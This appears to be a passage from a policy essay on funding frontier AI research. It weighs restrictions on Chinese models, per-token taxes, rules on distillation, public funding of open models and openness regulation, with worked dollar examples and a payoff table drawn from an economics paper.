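The chairs mainly wanted to reduce security risks and dependence on China, but their findings are also relevant to research incentives. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. If so, a restriction would protect American labs from some subsidized competition.

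How much a ban on Chinese models protects a lab depends on where the lab sells. In the worked example, equivalent products reduce the lab's margin by $300 million a month. If 60 percent of that loss is in the United States, and Chinese models cause all of the American loss, a complete American ban would save the lab at most $180 million a month. The actual saving would be smaller, because customers could still choose Amazon Ergo, Muse Spark Open or a rival closed model. A ban limited to federal contractors and infrastructure would save even less.

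The same report recommends building an American open-weight alternative. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says the investigation also considered whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. A cheap and capable American model would spare them that choice, but it would take business from closed labs just as Kimi does. The two recommendations therefore work against each other as a way to protect research funding, although they make sense together as security policy.

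Restrictions would be difficult to enforce. The committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. A broad restriction would also disrupt many businesses, since Chinese models account for nearly 60 percent of the tokens that US companies use on OpenRouter, according to OODA Loop.

Lambert's essay quotes reporting that the White House had considered a narrower order, under which American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. It would have raised hosts' costs without banning private use of the weights.

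The White House published a framework in August 2026 that relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes domestic rules that penalize open-weight systems, arguing that they would favor closed systems and let other countries lead in open models.

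### A charge per token

A government could also charge sellers for each token they process. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose surcharges at the point of sale to protect government revenue and living standards if AI disrupts the economy. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices. Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, according to Fortune (2026).

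Who benefits from a token tax depends on its design. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 10 percent to the cost of a model priced at $5, but doubles the cost of one priced at 50 cents. If the charge applied to everyone, it would make cheap open models less attractive relative to expensive closed ones. If Cuban's exemption covered hosts that sell open-weight models, only closed models would become more expensive. A percentage tax like Amodei's would leave the ratio between open and closed model prices about the same.

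These proposals aim to raise public revenue, so none of them would by itself pay for frontier research. A government could pass the money to developers, which would resemble Moonshot's request that large hosts share their revenue with it. The government would then have to decide who did the research behind each model. For example, Moonshot built K3, but academics developed much of the model's attention method, and Anthropic says Moonshot distilled Claude.

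### Blocking or permitting distillation

A closed lab that publishes nothing can still have its models copied through repeated queries, and rules against this practice, called distillation, would help it keep its lead. A bill that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026 would direct the government to identify organizations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models this way. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the bill would also prompt officials to consider trade restrictions and emergency economic sanctions. According to Albergotti's *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (2026), American labs regard the Chinese models as essentially stolen goods.

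Thompson proposed nearly the opposite in Stratechery. He wants a law that makes collecting data for AI training fair use, meaning that it doesn't infringe copyright, and that bars terms of service from forbidding distillation, at least for American companies. He argued that American open-weight developers obey those terms while Chinese developers ignore them, so the Americans learn from Chinese models that were distilled from American closed ones. He also saw little difference between distilling a model and the labs' own training on text from the open internet.

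His proposal would make it easier for American followers to catch up. Suppose it shortened the lag in the worked example from seven months to five. The lab would earn $600 million less, turning its $300 million profit into a $300 million loss. The fair use rule would compensate labs by protecting them from copyright claims over their own training data, but that protection would have to be worth at least $300 million to this lab for the project to break even.

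Both policies may have only modest effects, since distillation was probably not the main reason for K3's success. Thompson expects the leading labs to do well even if followers can distill freely. He also thinks a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, because distillation is done through ordinary queries.

### Public funding of open models

Two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill that advanced in September would promote the use of American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting existing models supports research less than funding new ones does.

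The effect on total research depends on what the government funds. A public model that competes directly with Claude or GPT could reduce private research by more than it adds, as in the economic model of crowding out Bostrom cited. Funding training methods, shared data or safety tests would take fewer customers from private labs, and all labs could use the results.

A government could also pay a private lab to publish its model. If rivals would otherwise catch up after seven months, the lab in the worked example would lose $2.1 billion by publishing at launch. A payment of that amount would leave its profit at $300 million, and customers would get the model at close to serving cost from the first day. But the lab knows more than the government about its likely sales, so it could ask for more than it would lose. Its rivals would also lose customers to the published model without compensation.

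### Rules that reward openness

Some laws encourage openness by regulating open models more lightly. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation requirements. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study when such rules help. They note that the Act denies the exemption to open-source products that make money. That discourages developers from charging license fees, one of the few ways they can recover research costs from a published model.

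In the paper's model, a lab owns a general-purpose model of performance b, and another company adapts it for a particular use. The two first agree how to split revenue. The lab then chooses how open to be, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and pays a penalty if it falls below the regulator's threshold. The adapter decides last how much to improve the model. If the lab chooses openness w and has negotiated a share d of the revenue from the closed part, the adapter raises performance to

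b + w × (1 − d × (1 − w) − c × w) / 2

where c is the cost of running the model. The improvement doesn't depend on b, so it matters far more to a weak model than to a strong one.

The table applies the paper's formulas with c set to 0.01 and assumes that openness slightly benefits the lab's reputation. The rule requires the lab to be at least half open. The revenue shares under the rule are illustrative.

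| Base model | Rule | Lab's share of closed revenue | Final performance | Lab's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (0.1) | None | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak (0.1) | Half open | 80% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Strong (1.0) | None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Strong (1.0) | Half open | 100% | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

With a weak model, both companies gain from the rule. They can't get this result on their own, because once the adapter has agreed to give the lab 80 percent, the lab earns more by closing the model. A penalty of about 0.02 is enough to prevent the lab from doing so. With a strong model, the rule helps the adapter a little but costs the lab a lot, and the lab would rather pay a penalty of up to 0.88 than comply.

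Qiu and colleagues' main result is that openness rules can benefit both the lab and the adapter when base models are weak, but can at best shift value from the lab to the adapter when base models are strong. If the openness threshold is high and the penalty is too small to change the lab's choice, the lab stays closed and the penalty is a pure loss. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the lab withdraws the model.

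The size of the lab's loss depends heavily on the assumption that better models cost more to release. In the last row, that cost alone is 0.5. Labs may spend more on documentation and risk management for stronger models, but the paper doesn't estimate how much.

The paper also takes the quality of the base model as given, so it doesn't examine how a rule would affect research spending, but the table suggests the rule would discourage it. Without the rule, a lab with a strong model earns 0.44 more than one with a weak model. If the rule forces both labs to open their models, the difference falls to 0.05, which leaves little reason to pay for the research that makes a model strong.
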